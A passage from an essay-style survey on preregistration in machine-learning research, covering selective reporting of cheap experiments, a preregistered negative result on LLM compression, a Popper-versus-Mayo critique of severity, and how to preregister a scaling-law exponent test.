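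Simon and colleagues emphasise that experiments on neural networks are unusually easy to repeat, which makes it easy to check results independently, but also to try many quantities and report only one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) considers the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs almost nothing, and replies that preregistration provides the restraint that cost used to impose. Since researchers could still run the experiment first and register it afterwards, the proposed template asks them to disclose their pilot tests. They may still explore if they label the work as exploratory.

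*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) registered one prediction for a whole group of studies on small language models, to be judged by their joint outcome. The result was negative. The paper says that N independent tests have N times the power of one, but this is true only if the tests share no flaw, a condition that also applied to Perrin's routes.

Preregistration also has critics. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) distinguishes Mayo's idea of severity from that of Karl Popper, who introduced the term. For Popper, readers can judge a test's severity from the hypothesis, the evidence and the background knowledge, so they don't need a record of the researchers' plans. For Mayo, the procedure matters, but if researchers may deviate from their plan, the plan no longer determines how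 often the procedure would go wrong.

This criticism is strongest when a theory allows no choices, but the formula γ/(2β) allows several. To register a test of it, researchers would publish γ, β and the predicted exponent before training the first model. They would also publish the range of dataset sizes and how they will treat the irreducible loss, which can change the measured exponent considerably.
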